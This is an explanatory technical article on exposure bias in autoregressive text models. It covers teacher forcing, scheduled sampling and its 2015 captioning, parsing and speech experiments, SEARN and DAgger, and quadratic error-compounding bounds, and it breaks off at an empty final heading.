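# Exposure bias and scheduled sampling: what happens when sequence models are trained only on correct prefixes

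## How models learn from correct prefixes and then continue from their own

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how developers train text-generating models and how those models later produce text. Most such models, from the translation systems of the 2010s to current chatbots, are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, based on the input and the tokens so far. During training, the earlier tokens come from a correct example, but in use the model generates them itself and they may contain mistakes. The usual worry is that a model trained only on correct text will continue badly after its own mistakes. Researchers have argued since 2015 over how much harm this does, and over remedies such as scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own tokens into training.

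### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. For instance, Wang and Sennrich (2020) split their text into sub-word pieces with a shared vocabulary of 32,000 units in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. A prefix consists of the output tokens that come before the one being predicted.

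At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole output. For an input x and an output y₁ … yₙ:

q(y₁ … yₙ | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over sequences. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that, for any such distribution, some next-token predictor can therefore represent it exactly, so producing text one token at a time is not a handicap in principle.

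Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the model's parameters until the reference outputs are as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. This sum is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In Wang and Sennrich's test data, the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden." has the reference translation "We found him." Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "We" as the first token, 0.3 to "found" after "We", 0.8 to "him" after "We found", and 0.9 to the full stop after "We found him". The product of these probabilities is about 0.13, and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 2.04. More than half of the loss (1.20) comes from "found".

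Every prefix in this calculation is a gold prefix, meaning one taken from the reference. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, stresses that this follows from combining maximum likelihood with the chain rule. If the model's own word replaces a gold word in one of the conditions, the sum no longer equals the log-probability of the reference sentence. Training on gold prefixes is commonly called teacher forcing. The name goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), who, in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, described replacing a unit's actual output with a "teacher signal" in later computation and presented this as a trick already in frequent use.

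Gold prefixes also make training faster. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can process all positions of a sequence together, using a mask that hides later tokens from each position. The reference is complete before training starts, so a single pass yields all four predictions for "We found him." If the model's own tokens were the input, it would have to make the second prediction before the third. Recurrent networks, the older design, process the sequence step by step even with gold prefixes, and notes on a 2023 Stanford lecture, *Stanford CS236*, list this as one of their inefficiencies. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) attributes both stable and efficient training to teacher forcing, and identifies the mismatch at inference as its drawback.

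### One sentence in training and in use

The same model now translates the sentence by itself, always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding). If, after "We", it gives "lost" a probability of 0.4 and "found" a probability of 0.3, it wrongly chooses "lost" as the second word.

| Step | Training: model reads | Training: target | Use: model reads | Use: model produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
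| 1 | German sentence | We | German sentence | We |
| 2 | German sentence + "We" | found | German sentence + "We" | lost |
| 3 | German sentence + "We found" | him | German sentence + "We lost" | him, or something worse |
| 4 | German sentence + "We found him" | . | German sentence + "We lost" + its third word | depends on the third word |

The first two rows are the same in training and in use. The model made its mistake on a correct prefix, so exposure bias cannot have caused it. The model had not learned the translation well enough. In training, the preference for "lost" produces a high loss at step 2 but does not affect the later prefixes, because step 3 starts from "We found" whatever the model would have chosen. In use, "lost" stays in the prefix for the rest of the sentence.

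Opinions differ about step 3. The model may never have been trained on "We lost" as the start of a translation of this sentence. It might still produce "him" and a full stop, leaving only one wrong word in the translation. Or it might continue with a fluent sentence about losing things that no longer matches the German. Only these additional errors, not the original wrong word, count as an effect of exposure bias.

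### Two distributions of prefixes

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues introduced the term "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They argued that a model trained on words drawn from the data distribution must then continue from words drawn from its own distribution, which makes generation brittle because errors may accumulate. The definition combines a difference in inputs with a claim about its consequences, and it helps to state the two separately.

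Here p(prefix) is the probability that a prefix of a given length occurs in the data, and q(prefix) is the probability that the model produces it. In the example, p("We lost") is practically zero for this German sentence. If the model draws tokens according to its probabilities, q("We lost") is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If it decodes greedily, and "We" is the most probable first token, q("We lost") is 1. The mismatch therefore depends on the decoding method as well as on the model. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) includes the decoding method in its definition for this reason. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) mainly used plain random sampling, partly because methods that keep only the more likely tokens give cleaner prefixes and could hide the problem.

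A gap between p and q does harm only if the model predicts the next token worse, on average, over prefixes from q than over prefixes from p. This is hard to measure because no reference translation shows which token should follow "We lost". Arora and colleagues posit an oracle, an ideal model that gives the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix, and use a fine-tuned language model in its place in their experiments. The accuracy of any such measurement depends on how closely the substitute matches the oracle.

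Some definitions of exposure bias are looser and include differences that aren't faults. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) formally defines it as an inequality between the model's next-token probabilities after its own prefix and after the gold prefix. Those probabilities should differ when the prefixes do, since even a perfect translator would expect different words after "We have" than after "We found".

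A network's internal state can differ depending on whether it continues from a correct prefix or from its own output. *Professor Forcing* (2016) plotted the hidden states of recurrent networks, which are the vectors that summarize the prefix, and found that during free generation they drift out of the region they occupy under teacher forcing. The plots don't show how much worse the text gets.

The same mismatch exists in the supervised fine-tuning of current language models, which also normally trains on the correct prefixes of example outputs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it in terms of imitation learning, where each prefix is a "state" and the distribution of states differs between training and use. The paper also claims that a model that drifts will fail to detect its error and continue reasoning to "total logical collapse".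 That claim is much stronger than the claim that the mismatch exists, and it needs separate evidence.

### Why an exact model would be free of it

Suppose a model's next-token probabilities matched those of the data after every prefix the data can contain. Bachmann and Nagarajan state formally that sampling from such a model token by token is the same as sampling from the data. Then q = p, and there would be no exposure bias. Greedy decoding would still favour some prefixes over others, but it would produce only prefixes that can occur in the data, and the model's predictions would be exact after all of them.

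Teacher forcing trains the model's distribution q to match the data distribution p. Averaged over the data, the cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The divergence is zero only when q = p. Exposure bias therefore arises because learning is imperfect. The data are finite, the model has limited capacity, and training may stop short of the optimum.

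The loss also penalizes some errors less than others. Suppose a model matches the true distribution except that, at every step, it shifts 1% of its probability onto tokens that never occur in that context. Its loss rises by only about 0.01 per token, but sampling any of those tokens produces a prefix with p = 0, and the training data contain no examples of how to continue it. A model can therefore look nearly perfect on held-out text and still occasionally generate a prefix unlike those it was trained on.

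Schmidt concludes from this that what people call exposure bias is a failure to generalise, since a model with enough capacity could match its training distribution under teacher forcing. In his account, people judge this failure by some standard other than likelihood, which they usually leave unstated. He treats teacher forcing as the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias as the symptom. This distinction is a useful correction to papers that use the two terms interchangeably. The problem remains, though, because every real model generalises imperfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise the separate concern that on some tasks teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate predictor even on correct prefixes.

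### Three mismatches that are easy to confuse

Exposure bias is a mismatch between the gold prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it later generates itself. Domain shift is a separate mismatch, between the inputs a model is trained on and those it later receives. Wang and Sennrich trained a system on medical text and then gave it sentences from other fields. It translated one of them, "Wir haben ihn gefunden.", as "Do not pass it." In this case at least, the trouble begins with the input, because the model has to assign a probability to "Do" before there is any prefix. Wang and Sennrich suspect that reliance on the prefix then makes matters worse, so the two mismatches can interact, but they call for different repairs. The difference matters for graders, language models that score other systems' responses, because an unusual response is an outside input to the grader even when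 another model wrote it.

The third mismatch is between the training loss and the evaluation measure. Cross-entropy scores the model one token at a time against the reference. Translation researchers have often judged the finished output with BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared by the output and the reference. A model can improve on one measure without improving on the other. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (Wiseman and Rush, 2016) follows Ranzato and colleagues in listing this "loss-evaluation mismatch" as a separate problem from exposure bias, but the two still tend to be discussed together. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (2018), for example, covers both in one appendix headed "Exposure Bias".

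A model that outputs only one token cannot have exposure bias, because it has no output prefix. It can still receive unusual inputs, and its training loss can still differ from the measure people care about.

Confusing the mismatches can lead readers to misinterpret results. Ranzato and colleagues' method trains on the model's own predictions and also optimises the evaluation measure directly, so when it beats teacher forcing, the gain could come from either change. Wiseman and Rush add another possible factor, label bias. A standard model's next-token probabilities must sum to one after any prefix, so the continuations of "We lost" receive as much total probability as the continuations of "We found", however poor the first prefix is. This constraint is part of the model's design, so changing only the training prefixes would not remove it.

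### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish how much damage exposure bias could do under stated assumptions, or whether a training method aims at the right distribution, but a worst-case bound may be far from what real models do. Comparisons between training methods show developers which one produces better output, but seldom isolate the reason. He and colleagues stress that whether exposure bias is serious and whether a new method improves generation are related but different questions. Tests on a model that is already trained come closer to answering the first. The experimenter replaces the model's own prefix with a correct one, or damages a correct one, and examines what follows, although the result depends on the decoding method and the score. Experiments with unfamiliar inputs can reveal reliance on the prefix that ordinary test sets miss, but they introduce a second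 mismatch. The findings can also depend on the choice of measure. Both He and colleagues and Arora and colleagues studied models of Wikipedia text. He and colleagues found a limited loss that did not grow with the length of the prefix, while Arora and colleagues, measuring distance from their stand-in oracle, reported errors that grew almost with the square of the length.

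## Scheduled sampling: the 2015 method and its experiments

A model trained only on correct prefixes has not been trained to continue from a wrong one such as "We lost". The direct remedy is to include such prefixes in its training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) did this and tested the method on image captions, parse trees and speech. The networks were recurrent and small, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still used as a baseline. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) used it to fine-tune Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. Accuracy on the maths problems in GSM8K rose from 44.7% to 46.4%, while accuracy on those in MathQA stayed just below 60%.

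### The algorithm

Training examples pass through the network in small groups called mini-batches. For mini-batch number i, a schedule sets a probability ε, which falls as training proceeds. Each reference output in the mini-batch then goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the input and predicts the first token. The loss is the negative log-probability of the gold token, as in teacher forcing.
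2. A coin flip determines which token joins the prefix. With probability ε it is the gold token. Otherwise it is the model's own, either a random draw from the probabilities the model has just computed or the most probable token.
3. The model predicts the next token from this prefix. The target is still the gold token for that position, whatever the prefix now contains.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new coin flip each time, until the reference ends.
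5. The optimiser adds up the losses and adjusts the parameters to reduce them.

Scheduled sampling is the same as teacher forcing when ε = 1. When ε = 0, the model trains entirely on its own prefixes, which Bengio and colleagues call "always sampling".

With ε at 0.5 and the model drawing tokens at random from its probabilities, the earlier example "We found him." can produce the prefix "We lost". The model gives "We" a probability of 0.6 at the start, so "We" enters the prefix with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. After "We", it gives "lost" a probability of 0.4, and the coin flip selects the model's token half the time, so "lost" comes next with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model therefore trains on "We lost" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of its passes over this sentence. It would never do so under teacher forcing, though it produces this prefix 24% of the time in free generation.

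If ŷ stands for the tokens in the mixed prefix, the loss is:

loss = −log q(y₁ | x) − log q(y₂ | x, ŷ₁) − … − log q(yₙ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₙ₋₁)

Scheduled sampling's loss differs from the ordinary cross-entropy loss only in the prefixes used to predict each token. But the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár soon argued that minimising this modified loss can lead a model to the wrong distribution.

Keeping the gold target works well enough after "We lost", where "him" is still a sensible next word. It works less well when the model's token puts the sentence out of step with the reference. Hal Daumé III, who had worked on similar methods for years, gave an example in a 2016 blog post, *a dagger by any other name scheduled*. The reference is "The little bird flew into the mailbox", but the model skips "little" and produces "bird" as its second word. The best third word is then surely "flew", but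 the gold token in that position is "bird", so the model learns to write "The bird bird flew into the mailbox". Daumé was surprised that this caused no visible trouble in the experiments.

The optimiser also treats the tokens in the prefix as fixed. If "lost" enters the prefix and makes "him" harder to predict, training improves the prediction of "him" after "We lost", but the error on "him" doesn't make the model less likely to choose "lost". (The loss at the second position does, because the target there is "found".) Bengio and colleagues left backpropagation through these choices to future work. *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) lists the missing gradient among the method's limitations. It attributes the problem to the discontinuity of picking the most probable token, and warns that training can become slow and unstable as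 a result.

The method needed a separate coin flip for each token. When Bengio and colleagues flipped once per sequence instead, so that a sentence's prefix was either entirely gold or entirely generated by the model, the captions were about as poor as with always sampling. They suspected that consecutive errors reinforce each other early in training, when the model is still inaccurate. Flipping for each token breaks up these runs of errors with gold tokens.

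The method added no noticeable training time, because in a recurrent network the model's own token is ready when the next step needs it.

### SEARN, an older way of mixing

Researchers in structured prediction, the prediction of outputs with many interdependent parts, had already mixed correct and learned decisions. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presented an algorithm called SEARN for tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence with its part of speech. SEARN starts with a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, that has access to the correct labels. It runs the policy over the training data and, for every possible action at every state along the way, computes how much more loss the finished output would have if one took that action and then followed the policy, compared with taking the best action.

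SEARN trains a classifier on these costs and combines it with the old policy. At each decision, the new policy uses the classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise. The cycle then repeats, so the states come more and more from learned decisions. At the end, SEARN discards the part of the policy that relied on the labels, since they aren't available when the system is in use.

Scheduled sampling keeps SEARN's random mixing but doesn't score each possible next word by the sentence it leads to. After "The bird", SEARN would compare the finished sentences that follow from "bird" and from "flew", and assign "flew" the lower loss. Scheduled sampling uses the third word of the reference as the target, whatever that word is. This makes it much simpler, and it doesn't have to search thousands of words for the best next one.

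Bengio and colleagues gave a different reason for not using SEARN: it trains a new model in every cycle. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they wrote that one captioning model took about a week to train and that a loop of such runs would be prohibitive. One reviewer had objected that nothing in SEARN rules out training a single model continuously, and that the paper had no serious comparison with earlier methods. Daumé also criticised the paper for not relating its method to the existing literature. He thought the closest earlier method was DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm that can train a model continuously, and that the only real difference in how the two mix correct and learned decisions was the exact schedule. Because the experiments include neither SEARN nor DAgger, they can show that scheduled sampling improves on teacher forcing, but not that it improves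 on its predecessors.

### Three schedules

At the start of training, the model's own tokens are close to random and teach it little. Towards the end they resemble what it will produce in use. Bengio and colleagues therefore lower ε gradually, an approach they describe as curriculum learning (starting with an easy version of a task and making it harder). They propose three formulas, where i is the number of the mini-batch:

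- Linear decay: ε = max(ε_min, k − c × i). The value falls by c at each step from a starting point k, down to a floor ε_min.
- Exponential decay: ε = kⁱ, with k below 1.
- Inverse sigmoid decay: ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)), with k at least 1.

The constant k has a different role in each formula. In the inverse sigmoid, it sets both when ε falls and how fast. ε reaches one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, exp(i/k) = k, which happens at i = k × ln k, or step 6,908 for k = 1,000. The table compares this curve with an exponential curve (k = 0.9999) and a linear one (a start at 1, a slope of 0.00007 and a floor of 0) that reach one half at roughly the same step.

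| Step i | Inverse sigmoid | Exponential | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 6,908 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

With the inverse sigmoid schedule, the model trains almost entirely on gold prefixes for several thousand steps, then switches to its own within about the same number of steps. The exponential schedule introduces the model's tokens much earlier, when they are worst, yet still uses gold tokens over a third of the time at step 10,000.

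Bengio and colleagues used the inverse sigmoid schedule for captions and parsing and the linear schedule for speech. They never compared the three schedules on the same task, which Daumé also criticised. They told reviewers that the right schedule depends on the task and that they had chosen it using validation data, which is held out from training. Keeping ε very high for a while at the start usually helped, and training that began with a low ε often never converged.

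### Image captions

The captioning model learned from 75,000 images in MSCOCO, a public collection with five human captions per image. A network already trained on images turned each picture into a vector, which the captioning network received as if it were the first word. The captioning network had one layer of 512 LSTM units (recurrent units designed to retain information over many steps) and a vocabulary of 8,857 words. The scores come from another 5,000 images. METEOR and CIDEr, like BLEU-4, measure how much a generated caption's wording overlaps with human captions, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare and informative phrases.

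| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only (baseline) | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Gold only, with dropout | 28.1 | 23.9 | 87.0 |
| Gold and the model's own (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Gold and uniformly random words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own only (always sampling) | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling scored 1.8 points higher than the baseline on BLEU-4 and 2.6 points higher on CIDEr, but almost the same on METEOR. It also did better in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble of five models trained with scheduled sampling scored 32.3 on BLEU-4, compared with 30.7 for an ensemble of ten baseline models.

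The row with random words was added because a reviewer wondered whether scheduled sampling was simply a regulariser, meaning a kind of noise that keeps a network from memorising its training data. Random words provide noise unrelated to the model's typical mistakes. If they had worked as well as the model's own words, the mismatch would not have been needed to explain the gain. They helped, but less, producing 0.4 of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4 (under a quarter) and 1.4 of the 2.6-point gain in CIDEr (more than half).

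The comparison is not quite like for like, however, because a random draw from 8,857 words almost never matches the gold word, while the model's own word often does. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports that about 70% of tokens match in an English-to-German system. At that rate, with ε at 0.5, the model's own tokens would change only 15% of the prefix, while random tokens would change almost 50%. Captions allow more freedom than translations, so fewer of the model's words probably match, but random words must still alter more of the prefix at the same ε. The smaller gain from random words may mean that they are the wrong kind of noise, or only that there were too many of them. A control with the same number of altered words would have separated the two explanations.

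Differences this small also call for caution. The captioning table has one score per method and no spread across repeated training runs. Bengio and colleagues chose all other settings on the baseline and tuned only ε for scheduled sampling, which gave the new method one more setting to adjust. The result was sensitive to ε, with CIDEr rising from 89.5 to 92.1 and then dropping abruptly to 89.6 as they made the schedule more aggressive. The peak equals the published score, which suggests that they selected the schedule on the same images they used for the reported results. That would slightly inflate the method's score.

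Always sampling from the model failed badly. The network's early output was meaningless, so it had to learn captioning from meaningless prefixes, and it never recovered. This result rules out the simplest reading of the mismatch argument, that training should just copy the conditions of use, because on this task the model needed gold tokens in its training prefixes.

Google used scheduled sampling in its entry to the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge, which tied for first place with Microsoft Research in the human evaluation. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) had improved their earlier system by 8 points of BLEU-4, and in *Show and Tell* they credit scheduled sampling with up to 1.5 of those points. A better image network and a narrower search for the best caption contributed 2 points each, so the victory is weak evidence for scheduled sampling in particular. Their results also show that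 BLEU-4 is a poor measure of caption quality. Human captions scored only 21.7 on their development images, against 32.1 for the tuned system. Yet the challenge's judges rated only 27% of Google's captions as equal to or better than a human's, compared with 64% of captions written by another human.

### Parse trees

The second task was constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases. The model wrote the tree as a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary of 128. It again had one layer of 512 LSTM units, but with an attention mechanism, which lets the network weight parts of the input differently at each step. The training set contained only 40,000 sentences. Bengio and colleagues tested the model on a standard section of *Wall Street Journal* text and reported F1, a score that penalizes both missing phrases and wrongly added ones.

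Scheduled sampling raised F1 from 86.54 to 88.08. Dropout, a regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the baseline to 87.0, and the two methods together reached 88.68. Always sampling produced so many invalid trees that the paper gives no score.

This gain is harder to attribute to mismatch than the one in captioning. Most sentences have a single correct tree, and the next symbol was usually easy to predict. The parser's perplexity was 1.1, where 1 would mean complete certainty, compared with 7 for the captioning model. Late in training, the parser's own tokens would therefore nearly always have matched the gold ones, and scheduled sampling would have changed little. With so few training sentences, the gain could instead have come from noise that reduced overfitting.

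Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which of the two was responsible for the benefit. They stressed that it came on top of the benefit from dropout, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the effects of two regularisers can also add up, and the team ran no random-token control for parsing. Some early users simply treated the method as a regulariser. Jaitly, one of its inventors, worked with Gkioxari and Toshev on a network that located the joints of a human body one after another, and their paper presented scheduled sampling as a way to mitigate overfitting (Gkioxari, Toshev and Jaitly, 2016).

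### Speech

For speech, Bengio and colleagues used TIMIT, a small corpus of recorded sentences, with 3,696 sequences for training, 400 for validation and 192 for testing. Each recording is divided into short slices called frames, 304 on average. The model assigned each frame one of 180 labels, each standing for a phase of a speech sound. An older recognition system had supplied the correct labels. The network had two layers of 250 LSTM units, and at each step it read the current frame and the previous label.

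They lowered ε linearly over ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then kept it constant. Each figure in the table is an average over three trained models. The first error column gives the share of wrong labels when the previous label is always the gold one. The second gives the share when the model uses its own previous labels and a beam search with ten candidates chooses the sequence.

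| Training | ε at start | ε at end | Error with gold labels | Error when decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Third sampling schedule | 0.9 | 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Second sampling schedule | 0.5 | 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| First sampling schedule | 0.25 | 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always sampling | 0 | 0 | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The baseline had by far the lowest error when it was given gold labels, but the highest when it had to use its own predictions. Bengio and colleagues attributed this to the labels. A speech sound lasts for several frames, so the same label appears many times in a row, and only a few others can follow it. A network that always receives the correct previous label can do very well by repeating it, so training does little to make it use the audio. When it has to use its own predictions, the previous label may be wrong, and the network then repeats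 the error. The models trained with sampling could not rely on the previous label and had to learn from the audio. This effect was strongest in the model that always sampled, which in their view effectively ignored its own earlier predictions. Its error was about the same with gold labels as without them.

The gap of 31 points between the baseline's two scores overstates the damage from exposure bias. Gold labels make the next label much easier to predict, and no model has them in use, however it was trained. A better comparison is between models that all decode from their own predictions. On that measure, scheduled sampling lowered the error from 46.0% to 34.5%. The two columns also come from different data, the validation set and the test set, but this probably matters little because the first sampling schedule scored almost the same on both. The 11.5-point reduction is still by far the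 largest effect in the paper. The improvement grew steadily as the share of gold labels fell, except that always sampling did slightly worse than the first schedule.

Always sampling could work here because every frame brings new evidence about its own label, so a network that ignores the prefix can still classify the sound. The captioning network received the image only once, before the first word, and its only new input after that was the previous word. Without a usable prefix, it could not keep track of what it had already mentioned. Together, the two results suggest that training on a model's own tokens makes it rely less on the prefix and more on the input, which helps when the input is informative at every step but hurts when the output depends mainly on what came before. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later found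 that translation models trained with scheduled sampling also rely more on the input sentence.

The sampling models reached their best validation accuracy after about 9 epochs and then got worse, while the baseline kept improving until about the 14th. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the gradient they had left out was the cause. They also warned that their setup was unusual, because most speech recognisers at the time passed a network's predictions through another statistical model that smooths the labels. They expected that an attention model predicting speech sounds directly, without long runs of identical labels, would not neglect the audio in this way.

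Two months later, *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) offered a partial test. It described a Google system that used attention, wrote its transcripts letter by letter, and was trained on about three million voice searches. The researchers fed the model its own letters 10% of the time from the start of training, with no schedule. The share of wrong words fell from 16.2% to 14.1% on clean recordings and from 19.0% to 16.5% on noisy ones, so sampling helped even without repeated labels to copy. One possible reason is that the network had learned other ways of relying on text over sound. For "call aaa roadside assistance", even the model trained with sampling listed "call xxx roadside assistance" among its candidates, although "aaa" and "xxx" sound nothing alike, presumably because "xxx" was common in the training data. Sampling may instead have helped by acting as regularisation, which the experiment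 cannot rule out because it had no control that fed in random letters.

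## Theory: when small errors accumulate along a sequence

In the 2015 speech experiments, the model trained only on correct labels made far more errors when it continued from its own predictions than when it continued from correct labels. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying demonstrations, have derived mathematical limits on how large such gaps can become. In the standard example, a program learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. A small steering error takes the car to a position that the human never drove through, where the program has no examples, so its next decision may be worse.

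### Teacher forcing as behaviour cloning

Imitation learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and a policy that chooses an action in each state. An expert demonstrates the task, and the simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in every state the expert visited. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text.

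| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The input and the prefix |
| Action | The next token |
| Move to the next state | Adding the token to the prefix |
| Expert | The source of the reference text |
| Horizon (number of steps), T | Length of the output in tokens |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher forcing |

The parallel is limited because a car that drifts can return to the middle of its lane, while a wrong token stays in the prefix. For a text model, recovering therefore means continuing well despite the error or correcting it in later text.

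### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors under behaviour cloning can compound until the total cost grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert has one action for each state. Let ε be the policy's error rate, averaged over the steps, in states that the expert visits. The bound then follows from a short argument:

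1. Until its first mistake, the policy has acted exactly like the expert, so it is still in a state the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step in the expert's states.
2. After the mistake, the policy may be in a state that the training data do not cover. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at this step and every later one, which adds at most T.
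3. Adding up the steps gives an extra cost of at most T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T). The sum in brackets equals εT, so the extra cost is at most εT².

In the expert's states, the same policy would average only εT mistakes. The second factor of T comes entirely from the worst case in step 2. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes in the expert's states, while the bound on its extra cost is 10.

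Without further assumptions, nobody can replace the bound with one that grows more slowly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

This formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which a slip makes later predictions wrong until another slip makes them right again. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, it gives 28.7 mistakes, compared with 1 when the model always reads the correct previous symbol. For small ε, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to εT². However, this is a constructed problem, and it doesn't show how often real tasks behave this way.

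Arora and colleagues apply the bound to language models and place the total error between εT and εT². They compare their near-quadratic measurements against this range. They measure error by comparing the log-probabilities of the model and an ideal model, and assume that this measure is at least as large as the rate of wrong choices. The lower limit also rests on the assumption that a model predicts no better on its own prefixes than on real ones. This might not hold once a model has started to repeat itself, because repetitive text is easy to continue.

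### DAgger and the value of recovery

The quadratic bound allows for the worst after a mistake because behaviour cloning never trains the policy on what to do next. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, provides this training. Ross and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the researchers record the states it visits.
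3. The expert gives the right action for each of these states.
4. The new examples join the old ones, and the next policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the researchers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert can also share control while the policy collects data, which keeps poor early policies from reaching irrelevant states. Ross and colleagues found that letting the expert act only in the first round often works best.

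Their analysis depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε now stands for the policy's error rate in the states it visits itself, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε.

This follows from comparing two runs. In one, the policy performs the first t steps and the expert performs the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier, so the runs differ only in who acts at step t. If the policy and the expert choose the same action there, the expected cost is the same, and if they differ, it rises by at most u. Replacing the expert with the policy throughout a run takes T such changes, which together add at most uTε to the expected cost.

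The value of u depends on the task. After "We lost", a skilled translator would write "him" and a full stop, so the mistake adds only one wrong word. If total error is the number of wrong words, u is 1. If the expert can never repair a mistake, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger's guarantee needs more assumptions. The loss must be bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the expert's share of control must shrink exponentially from round to round, and each round must supply unlimited data. After roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy over all the states visited during training. Those states include ones reached after mistakes and may be harder than the expert's own, so ε may be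 larger than it was for behaviour cloning. If it is large enough, DAgger's linear bound can exceed behaviour cloning's quadratic one on short sequences.

DAgger's guarantee does not cover scheduled sampling, because scheduled sampling takes its targets from the reference instead of asking an expert what should follow the model's own prefix. Labeling millions of flawed prefixes is impractical for a human expert, so on-policy distillation uses a stronger language model as the expert.

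### One hundred steps with and without recovery

Suppose a model starts on the right track and has a 1% chance of leaving it at each step. If it can never return, the chance that it is off track at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these chances over 100 steps gives an average of 37.2 steps off track.

Now suppose that the model has a 50% chance of returning at each step after it has left. If p is the chance that it is off track at one step, the chance at the next step is

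0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p

This chance soon settles at 0.01/0.51, or just under 2%, and on average 1.9 of 100 steps are off track. The table shows this average for other lengths and for a lower chance of recovery.

| Length | No recovery | 10% chance of recovery per step | 50% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 10.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 steps | 37.2 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 200 steps | 114.3 | 17.4 | 3.9 |

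Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps triples the damage without recovery but only about doubles it with recovery. A 10% chance of returning at each step cuts the damage over 100 steps by more than three quarters. With a 50% chance, a departure lasts two steps on average. If an expert could do no better, u would be 2, and uTε would be 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, close to the exact result.

Recovery doesn't change the chance that the model stays on track for all 100 steps, which is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, in every column (its closeness to the 37.2 steps is a coincidence). But recovery raises the probability that the model is on track at step 100 from 36.6% to 91% with a 10% chance of recovering per step, and to 98% with a 50% chance.

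### The argument that long outputs must fail

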